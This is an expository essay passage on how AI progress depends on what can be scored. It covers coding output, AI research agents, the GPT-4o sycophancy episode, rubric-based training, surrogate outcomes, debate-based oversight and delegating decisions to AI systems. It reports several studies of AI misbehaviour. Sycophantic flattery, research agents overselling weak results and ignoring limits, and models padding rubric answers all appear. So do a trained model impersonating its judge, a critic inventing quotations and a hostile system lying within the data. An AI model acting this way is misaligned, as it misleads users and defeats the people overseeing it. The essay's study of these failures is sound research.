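In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ask whether AI tools lead to more finished software as well as more code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

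| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The figure for releases doesn't include any effect of agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software directly.

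Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at these stages as 0.25, on a scale where 0 means not at all and higher numbers mean more easily. For example, if code and human review matter equally to the finished product and the amount of review stays fixed, then under their type of formula, twice as much code would raise output by 21%, ten times as much by just under 26%, and unlimited code by 26%.

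They also looked at four app marketplaces, where developers have launched many more new apps since 2025. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

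These results support Catalini and colleagues' claim that checking has become the scarce part of the work. They are weaker evidence for verifier's law, because a stage can hold up production even when success at it can be measured. AI developers may not have automated it yet, or a company may still require a manager's signature.

### Research without an answer key

Research questions rarely come with tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run its language model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

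The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents began well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers. They dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and many of the objections were the same ones the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

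Verifier's law predicts the contrast between engineering and research, but it can't explain all of the failures. It is easy to tell whether an experiment runs, while deciding whether it has answered the question takes judgement. The agents also failed at things that were easy to check. They exceeded strict limits on the paper's length, which a program could have measured, and ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring. Agents may lose track of instructions during long projects, whether or not anyone can check the result.

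The study is also small, and the reviewers, who knew that AI had written the papers, may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, two of the researchers acknowledge that they were already known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself. They expect quick progress on the parts of AI research that have verifiable signals, such as making systems faster and cheaper to run.

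Some AI-generated papers have done better with anonymous reviewers. One scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop in 2025, and a company reported that a main conference had accepted another. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Anonymous review is also unreliable for human work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them.

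### When OpenAI rewarded approval

Most chatbot conversations have no tests or expert reviewers, but users can say whether they liked an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

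The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company admitting that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 3 and 9. If the ratings carry a fifth of the weight in the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.0 to 5.8. If they carry two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.0. The flattering answer comes out ahead once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even though the main reward still gives the candid answer 3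 points more.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied on approval. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* says the company had no test for excessive agreeableness and its usual evaluations found nothing wrong. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users who tried it rated it well.

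Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the flattery, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to leave her job can press thumbs-up immediately, but she may need a year to learn whether the advice was good, and OpenAI will probably never find out. The flattery was so obvious that users complained within days. A model that flattered people only a little could have earned the same good ratings without complaints.

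### Teaching, law, hiring and care

Several other occupations have a score that arrives quickly and a goal that takes much longer to judge.

| Work | What is easy to score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Practice answers, students' satisfaction | What students can do later without help |
| Legal advice | A fluent answer with citations | Whether the law supports it, and whether it helps the client |
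| Hiring | Interview ratings, job offers | How well people do the job, including those nobody hired |
| Care | How kind a message sounds | Whether the person is better off |

Catalini and colleagues imagine an AI tutor that raises satisfaction scores by giving students answers instead of making them think. Bastani and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a study of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who received different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The school could easily detect the problem by setting an exam without the chatbot, but it would be much harder to find out whether the students still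 enjoyed mathematics ten years later.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested specialised AI tools for legal research. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, in 17% to 33% of answers. A lawyer can find such errors by reading each source, but this uses up some of the time the tool saved, and a client without a lawyer may not know how to check. Newer systems may be more careful. In OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑6 Astra*, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, praises the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions, but this customer testimonial doesn't show whether clients received better advice.

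Results in hiring are more favourable. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel describe an experiment in which about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs had their first interview with either an AI system or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the final decision in both cases, so the experiment delegated only the collection of evidence. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still employed a month after starting. Staying for a month is closer to what an employer wants than a good interview is, though people can also stay in a job they do badly.

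Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Health professionals who didn't know which replies were ChatGPT's preferred them in 79% of evaluations and rated them far more empathetic. The doctors were volunteers who mostly wrote short replies to strangers, so this wasn't their best work. The researchers did not check whether the people who had asked the questions recovered or felt comforted. Care also includes work that can't be done by message, such as noticing that an elderly man has stopped eating.

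### Progress without an exact check

AI systems have become good at persuasion, which seems to contradict verifier's law, since no argument is correct in the way a proof is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to be more persuasive increased their effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%.

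Researchers can score persuasion without deciding what makes an argument good, by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. This score doesn't measure whether the argument is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is what we would expect from the multitask model if accuracy is the unmeasured goal, like thinking skills in the teaching example.

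Code quality is a better counterexample. METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in the quality of the code, which SWE-bench's tests don't score. This shows that developers can make progress on a quality that has no exact check, but it doesn't prove that a system learned to serve an unscored goal. Anthropic, which makes both models, may have rewarded quality in some other way, for instance with human ratings or a rubric (a list of grading criteria).

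Verifier's law is about how fast AI improves, but it is hard to say whether AI has improved more at proofs than at comforting people, because the two have no common scale. A fairer test would compare checkable and uncheckable qualities of the same work. METR's data allow a rough version of this test, because the same patches went through automatic tests and review by maintainers. The pass rate on the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1. The difference is in the direction Wei would predict, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

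## Can better measurement move the limit?

The maintainers in METR's study could judge code that no automatic test scored properly, but they could not read every attempt a model makes in training. Much of the research on measurement is about making this kind of judgement practical at that scale. Developers can write an expert's standards down as a checklist, use early results to predict later ones, or have AI systems help the judge. They can also start with an imperfect score and correct it as they see its effects.

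### Turning expert judgement into a checklist

A rubric used for training gives each of its criteria a weight. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward with this formula:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

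One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The table scores three invented answers with the rubric for this question, using the weights from one of the training methods.

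| Criterion | Weight | 150 units, with working | 150 units, with a reason only | 780 units, with working and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why a partial dose comes first | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
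| Says that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Doesn't give the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The dangerous answer in the last column scores higher than the short, safe one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how weighted sums allow this, since an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones. Designers can reduce the problem by grouping criteria so that none earns credit unless all are met. The judge can also make mistakes. The fourth criterion requires both the calculation and the safer dose, and a judge who accepted the calculation alone would raise the dangerous answer's reward to 0.68.

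Suppose the first answer also tells the doctor to stop the patient's insulin, which could kill him if diabetes caused the acidity. No criterion mentions insulin, so the reward stays at 0.81. If the answer instead added a sentence on the severity of the acidity and another on partial doses, the reward would rise to 1. Training therefore encourages the system to add anything the rubric might list, but gives it no reason to leave out a false statement.

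Rubrics make open-ended work much easier to train on. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training on rubrics that another model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, but this fell to 32.0% when the rubrics were written without those answers. Experts may therefore only need to supply good answers, which is less work than writing criteria. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it can miss qualities that its rubrics don't list.

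In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against rubrics damages those qualities. They trained a small open model on medical questions, with a strong judge applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then compared its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

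About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for checking facts or avoiding faults. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might include. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to their model's score, perhaps because useful ones are hard to think of in advance.

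Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the training target keeps changing. This can't teach the model a quality that the full rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts, which could add a missing quality if a person or program notices the omission.

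### Early signs of late results

A company that must wait a year to learn whether a change was good may look for a sign that appears within a week. Medical researchers call such a sign a surrogate outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard condition for relying on one. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received must give us no more information about the final outcome. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the final outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment.

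Suppose 80% of users who are satisfied with a social media feed after one week are still using it a year later, compared with 40% of the rest. Under the old feed, half the users are satisfied, so 60% stay. A new feed satisfies 75% of users, so 70% should stay if satisfaction predicts staying as well as it did under the old feed. But if the new feed pleases people with gossip that they soon tire of, and only half of its satisfied users stay, then only 47.5% of all users will stay, fewer than under the old feed even though more were satisfied after a week.

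A surrogate of this kind misled heart specialists in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate but harmed the patients in some other way.

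Researchers can combine several early signs into a surrogate that captures more of a treatment's effect than each sign does alone. But they can check Prentice's condition only by observing the final outcome under treatments like the new one. A surrogate can therefore shorten the wait for later decisions, but it can't replace an outcome that nobody ever observes. AI training makes the condition harder to rely on, because a retrained system may raise the surrogate in a way that no earlier system did.

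Mahmoud and colleagues tested an indicator that works during training and needs no outside judge. They showed the model a rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric describes without seeing it. In four training runs, the indicator correlated with the rubric scores from the three leading models at between 0.91 and 0.97. When training used a weak judge, the indicator stopped improving at about the same time as real progress stopped, although the training reward kept rising.

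But the indicator measures progress towards the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. A developer who relied on the indicator would have noticed the weak judge's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions.

### AI help for human judges

A judge who can't find a mistake may still recognise it once somebody points it out. This is the idea behind AI critique, where one system looks for faults in another's work, and debate, where two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. These methods can let a judge score a quality that she couldn't assess alone.

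In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried debate in training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers, but hid the answers from the training process. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

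| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the known answers. More important, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, while accuracy with the judge alone rose and then fell. The model trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by the end of training nearly all its solutions contained them. Developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked without known answers, so steady accuracy is a benefit beyond the two extra percentage points.

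The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking. An extra round for the author to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues haven't yet shown that any of this works where answers can't be checked, and they expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect there.

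Debates can also help people judge which claims are true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement. Groups of judges did better when the researchers weighted and combined their votes, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

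A debate may also fail because each side is trying to win. In a collaborative alternative, two AI advisers reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Debate also cannot supply missing evidence, such as how well a rejected job applicant would have done the job.

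### Correcting the score as harm appears

Designers can change the reward over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed with four attributes that matter. Rewarding only two of them, revenue and engagement quality, helped until all four reached 5, and did harm after that. They prove that total value can keep rising if designers update the reward regularly, even though the reward never covers all four attributes at once.

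The designers need to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much total value it adds for each extra unit of the limited resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

U is total value and C is the use of resources. In the feed, an attribute at level sᵢ has sensitivity 1/(2sᵢ), so lower levels mean higher sensitivity. Revenue and engagement start at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being start at 7, with a sensitivity of about 0.07, so the designers reward revenue and engagement first. Suppose they check again when those two have reached 6 and the others have fallen to 3.74. The sensitivities are now 0.083 and 0.134, so they switch the reward to diversity and well-being, and total value rises from 19.48 back towards its maximum of 20.

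Theorem 3 shows that rewarding the most sensitive attributes always helps if the system stays close to its starting point and wastes nothing. A system that wastes nothing may reduce well-being to gain revenue, but not by more than the gain requires. Without the no-waste assumption, the system could destroy well-being for a trivial increase in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

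The checks must also be frequent enough. If revenue and engagement are at 4 when the designers check, total value is 19.66 and the current reward is still the right one. If both reach 7 before the next check, total value falls to 16. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how fast the system changes the world between updates.

Updates of this kind can stall before total value reaches its maximum, because several attributes may tie for the highest sensitivity while resources spent on others could still be put to better use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together and requiring the system to hold the rest constant. Resources then move from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and the process converges on the best possible state.

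Updating the reward works only if, at each check, the designers can see the level of every attribute, including the ones they don't reward, and know how much each matters at that level. This is demanding, but less so than scoring every decision. A yearly survey could measure users' well-being often enough to guide updates to a slowly changing feed, even though nobody can measure how each item affects each user. Updating can therefore help with goals that are impractical to score continually, but not with goals that nobody observes or has thought to look for. People must also remain free to change the system's reward.

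Developers already revise rewards in less formal ways. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises a rubric's criteria using the model's errors during training, while keeping the original intended requirements. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues found new criteria by comparing answers from the model in training with those of a reference model, and reported gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Revisions of this kind start from a difference that some judge can detect.

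### Can evaluation keep up with new tools?

Wang and Huang argue that improvements in measurement will fall behind as AI agents gain tools, such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Each tool adds a quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more. An agent might read an invoice correctly and send a payment correctly, but pay an invoice that the supplier had already cancelled. The number of qualities is therefore at least

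N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2

where T is the number of tools and α is the share of pairs that interact in a way that matters. Covering each quality costs at least c, so an evaluation budget of C(T) covers no more than C(T)/c of them. Proposition 2 shows that if the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero.

Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the budget pays for five checks per tool.

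| Tools | Qualities to check | Checks the budget covers | Greatest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 595 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 5,000 | 10% |

The budget is more than enough for ten tools, and coverage collapses only when there are many. To maintain coverage, the budget would have to grow with the number of combinations. Wang and Huang think this is unsustainable, because adding a tool takes about the same resources each time, while checking it against all the existing ones takes more and more.

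The result depends on α staying the same as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang rule out the case where no tools interact, but each tool might interact with only a roughly fixed number of others. In the example, each of the 100 tools interacts with about ten others. If that were still true with 1,000 tools, there would be about 6,000 qualities to check, and the budget would still cover 83% of them. Which pattern is more realistic depends on the tools. A photo editor has little to do with most other tools, while an email tool can pass on mistakes from almost any of them.

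The more important assumption is that each combination creates a quality that needs its own check. Some combinations clearly create new problems, as when many driverless cars requested remote help at once during San Francisco's power cut. But one check can cover many combinations. A company can test whether each supplier received the right amount once, without checking every pair of tools involved in the payment. A rule against sending customers' data to outsiders also covers every pair of tools that could break it.

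Wang and Huang object that an overall score reduces many qualities to one number. This loses nothing important if the score falls by the right amount whenever a combination of qualities goes wrong, but scores rarely do so for problems their designers didn't expect. The agent would still get full marks on the payment test if it had also emailed the supplier's bank details to a stranger. The assumption is therefore more convincing for side effects than for failures that show up in the final result.

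Lower coverage also doesn't always mean more harm. Wang and Huang infer that it does, but their first proposition shows only that a partly scored system does worse than the ideal. In the earlier software example, removing the only reward cut coverage from half to nothing and brought the division of effort back to the ideal. Many of the 50,950 qualities may matter very little. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring its performance on unscored qualities, but they don't report doing so. Without such a test, the proposition is a good reason not to rely on a separate check for every combination, but weak evidence that agents with many tools can't be evaluated.

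### Do AI judges share the faults of what they judge?

AI judges make evaluation cheaper, which should help it keep pace with new tools. But many language models learn from similar text and training methods, so a judge may miss another model's mistakes because it would make them too. Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

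Some of the evidence supports this worry. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge had ruled that an answer met a criterion, but three leading models all judged that it did not. The weaker of the two training judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. The method would also have missed any error that all the models shared, because it counted a mistake only when all three leading models rejected the judge's decision.

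Carro and colleagues found that adding AI judges didn't significantly improve a group's accuracy, whereas weighted voting helped human judges. When the judges in a group were alike, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups, so the variety of judges may matter more than their number.

Other results are more encouraging. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the author and the critic were the same model, yet the critic learned to point out steps that the author had skipped. A model can evidently find faults in work like its own when it has an incentive to look for them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the three leading models also noticed that the trained model's answers had become less accurate and more long-winded when they judged without the rubric. In that case the rubric, rather than the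 judges' blind spots, had hidden the faults. These models also agreed with medical and scientific experts about as closely as human graders agree with one another.

People have shared blind spots too. The non-experts in Carro and colleagues' study were right less than half the time before the debate, so replacing an AI judge with a person doesn't guarantee a better score. Finding out what a group of AI judges misses requires comparing their verdicts with evidence that doesn't come from a similar model, such as a laboratory result or a deliberately planted fault. That comparison must include answers that all the judges approved, since an error they share causes no disagreement.

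## How should someone decide what to delegate?

Even with better measurement, a principal usually still has to take something on trust. She must decide whether to use the system anyway, and the alternative is usually a person who also makes mistakes. The diagnostic system in the earlier example missed 52 patients out of 100, while the doctors missed 70. Driverless taxis have blocked fire engines, but human drivers injure far more people per mile than driverless taxis do. An unmeasured flaw is therefore not enough to rule out delegation. The principal has to compare the system with the alternative without knowing exactly how flawed either one is.

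### Every problem, or only some

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. The person delegating weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options available to it. The paper assumes that both the person and the agent maximise expected utility, so each picks the option with the highest average value according to its own beliefs and values. The paper acknowledges that real AI systems often don't behave this consistently.

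In one of its examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to make her lose 5, gain 3 or gain 8. If she decides alone, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can first look into another box and learn one amount that isn't in hers. If he wanted exactly what she wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time Bob values an open box at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. He therefore opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves some good ones shut. Her average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

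If Bob's values were off by only half a unit in either direction, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned Bob. Alice should let him decide in that case, because misalignment harms her only when it changes a decision.

To trust Bob with every possible problem, Alice needs much more. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the two share the same values, she must trust his beliefs totally, meaning that whenever she learns that Bob expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t as well. Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents with different values. Once Alice has learned what Bob believes and wants, he must strictly prefer one action to another whenever she does.

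The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a problem that Alice should not delegate. Suppose that in some circumstances Alice would choose action a, even after learning everything about Bob's outlook, and Bob would choose b. Now imagine a problem where the choice between a and b matters only in those circumstances. Delegating that problem to Bob can only make Alice worse off. The argument requires that such a problem could actually come up, which it might not in a narrow job.

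The paper illustrates the narrower case with a bet on rain. Alice thinks rain is 50% likely, and somebody will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Bob always puts the chance at 60% or 40%, but he is too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60% and never rains when he says 40%. If the price is 0.50, he buys only when it is going to rain and gains 0.25 on average, while Alice would gain nothing on average by betting alone. If the price is 0.90, he never buys, although Alice would buy if she heard him say 60%. She disagrees with some of his choices, but at every price she does at least as well by delegating as by betting without his forecast.

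An agent's greater reach can also justify delegation. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes and gains an average of 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can reach two more boxes, both good, and averages 1.90. Alice would come out ahead even if he kept 1 for himself each time. But greater reach can do harm if it exposes the agent to worse problems. For comparing different sets of problems, average payoff is a safer guide than the score the paper uses, which counts every missed gain as an error. If Alice alone always gained 1, and Bob met opportunities worth 4 and took half of them, he would earn twice as much as she does, but Alice would get the better score.

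All these comparisons require an estimate of how much the principal loses through the agent's choices. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn this by delegating some of the time and comparing the results. That is reasonable for repeated, low-stakes decisions if she can see the payoff each time. When part of the payoff is invisible, she can still calculate how large the hidden loss would have to be to change her decision. Suppose an AI system diagnoses cars for $30 less than a mechanic, and an unnecessary repair costs $400. The system is worth using unless it recommends unnecessary repairs in at least 7.5 percentage points more jobs than the mechanic does. Second opinions on a random sample of jobs could show whether the difference is close to that threshold.

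### When the system might be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or harm her. She must decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each treated patient who needs it, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. She knows what share of patients need the treatment and chooses which of their attributes to reveal to the system. The system knows how those attributes relate to need and sends her a report on the relationship. She then treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment, according to the report. A hostile system may lie, but its report must fit the facts she already has.

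Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and she reveals an attribute that, unknown to her, exactly those patients have. A helpful system reports this, and she gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile system reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This agrees with her records, because two thirds of the other 60% is 40% of all patients. She then treats everyone without the attribute, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

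She can limit the damage by revealing less. If the attribute picks out slightly under 20% of patients, the system can't claim that half of the others need treatment, because that would come to more than 40% of all patients. It can therefore cause at most a fifth of patients to be wrongly treated. The table gives her payoff per patient, assuming the attribute separates patients who need treatment from those who don't.

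| Patients the attribute picks out | Helpful system | Hostile system | Average if 20% likely to be hostile | If 40% likely | If 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Just under 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

She should reveal the more informative attribute if the chance of hostility is below a third, the rarer attribute if it is between a third and a half, and neither if it is above a half. Revealing the rarer attribute matters only when between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, she should give the system full discretion if it is more likely to be helpful than hostile, and no discretion otherwise.

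A designer who knows more about the attributes can give the system more discretion. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and she can choose an attribute that might prove a patient needs it but could never make need very unlikely. If the system is equally likely to be helpful or hostile, her best choice picks out about 16% of patients and guarantees that at least 16% of any group need treatment. She gains 0.16 per patient from a helpful system and loses 0.11 to a hostile one. The loss is smaller because some of the patients she is tricked into treating needed it anyway. If she chooses attributes this way, she benefits from giving the system some discretion as long as the chance that it is hostile is below about 71%.

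The model assumes that a system is either completely aligned or completely hostile. Most of the failures in earlier sections came from systems that neglected a quality such as readability. Neglecting readability doesn't produce the most harmful code possible, so the worst-case assumption is too pessimistic for those systems. But a false report can fit all the available data even if the system isn't hostile, for example because its training rewarded plausible answers. The designer also needs to estimate the probability of hostility, and her check can't provide that estimate because the true and false reports both pass it.

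### Building a machine for the cases people hand over

So far the principal has chosen whether to use a fixed system, but the system's designer can also take into account when people will use it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) studies a person who decides case by case whether to hand a decision to a machine, which then acts without review. She must treat cases alike when she can't tell them apart. The machine has the same limitation, but it has different information and so groups cases differently.

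One example in the paper is a shopping agent that needs to know the most a customer should pay. Suppose this price depends on the kind of purchase, which only the customer knows, and on the state of the market, which only the agent can observe. The prices below, in dollars, come from the paper's worked example, and all sixteen cases are equally common.

| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
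|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss in each case is the square of the error. Working alone, the customer does best by guessing the average price for each kind of purchase, which is perfect for C and poor for the rest. A machine built for all sixteen cases estimates each price as the average for its market. In market 1 that is $14, because purchase C raises the average. But the customer never needs help with C, so the designer can leave it out. The machine's estimate in market 1 is then $5.33, which is much better for the purchases it will handle.

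| Who decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Customer, always | 204 |
| Machine built for all purchases, always | 202 |
| Customer for C, machine built for all purchases for the rest | 54.5 |
| Customer for C, machine built for A, B and D for the rest | 5.3 |
| Machine built for A, B and D, always | 268 |

The machine that works best in a team is therefore the worst one to leave in sole charge. Scoring each machine alone on every case would have led to the wrong choice for the team.

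Finding the best set of cases to leave to people is computationally hard in general. A designer could start with a general machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process can stop short of the best design, though in their simulations it often did well.

Their model assumes that the designer knows the right action in every case, and that the person knows whether she or the machine does better on each kind of case. The second assumption is doubtful when failures leave no record. A doctor who is wrongly confident about patients with fatigue will keep those cases for herself. A designer who retrains the machine only on the cases doctors hand over will make it worse at the ones where doctors most need help.

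### Splitting a job by what can be measured

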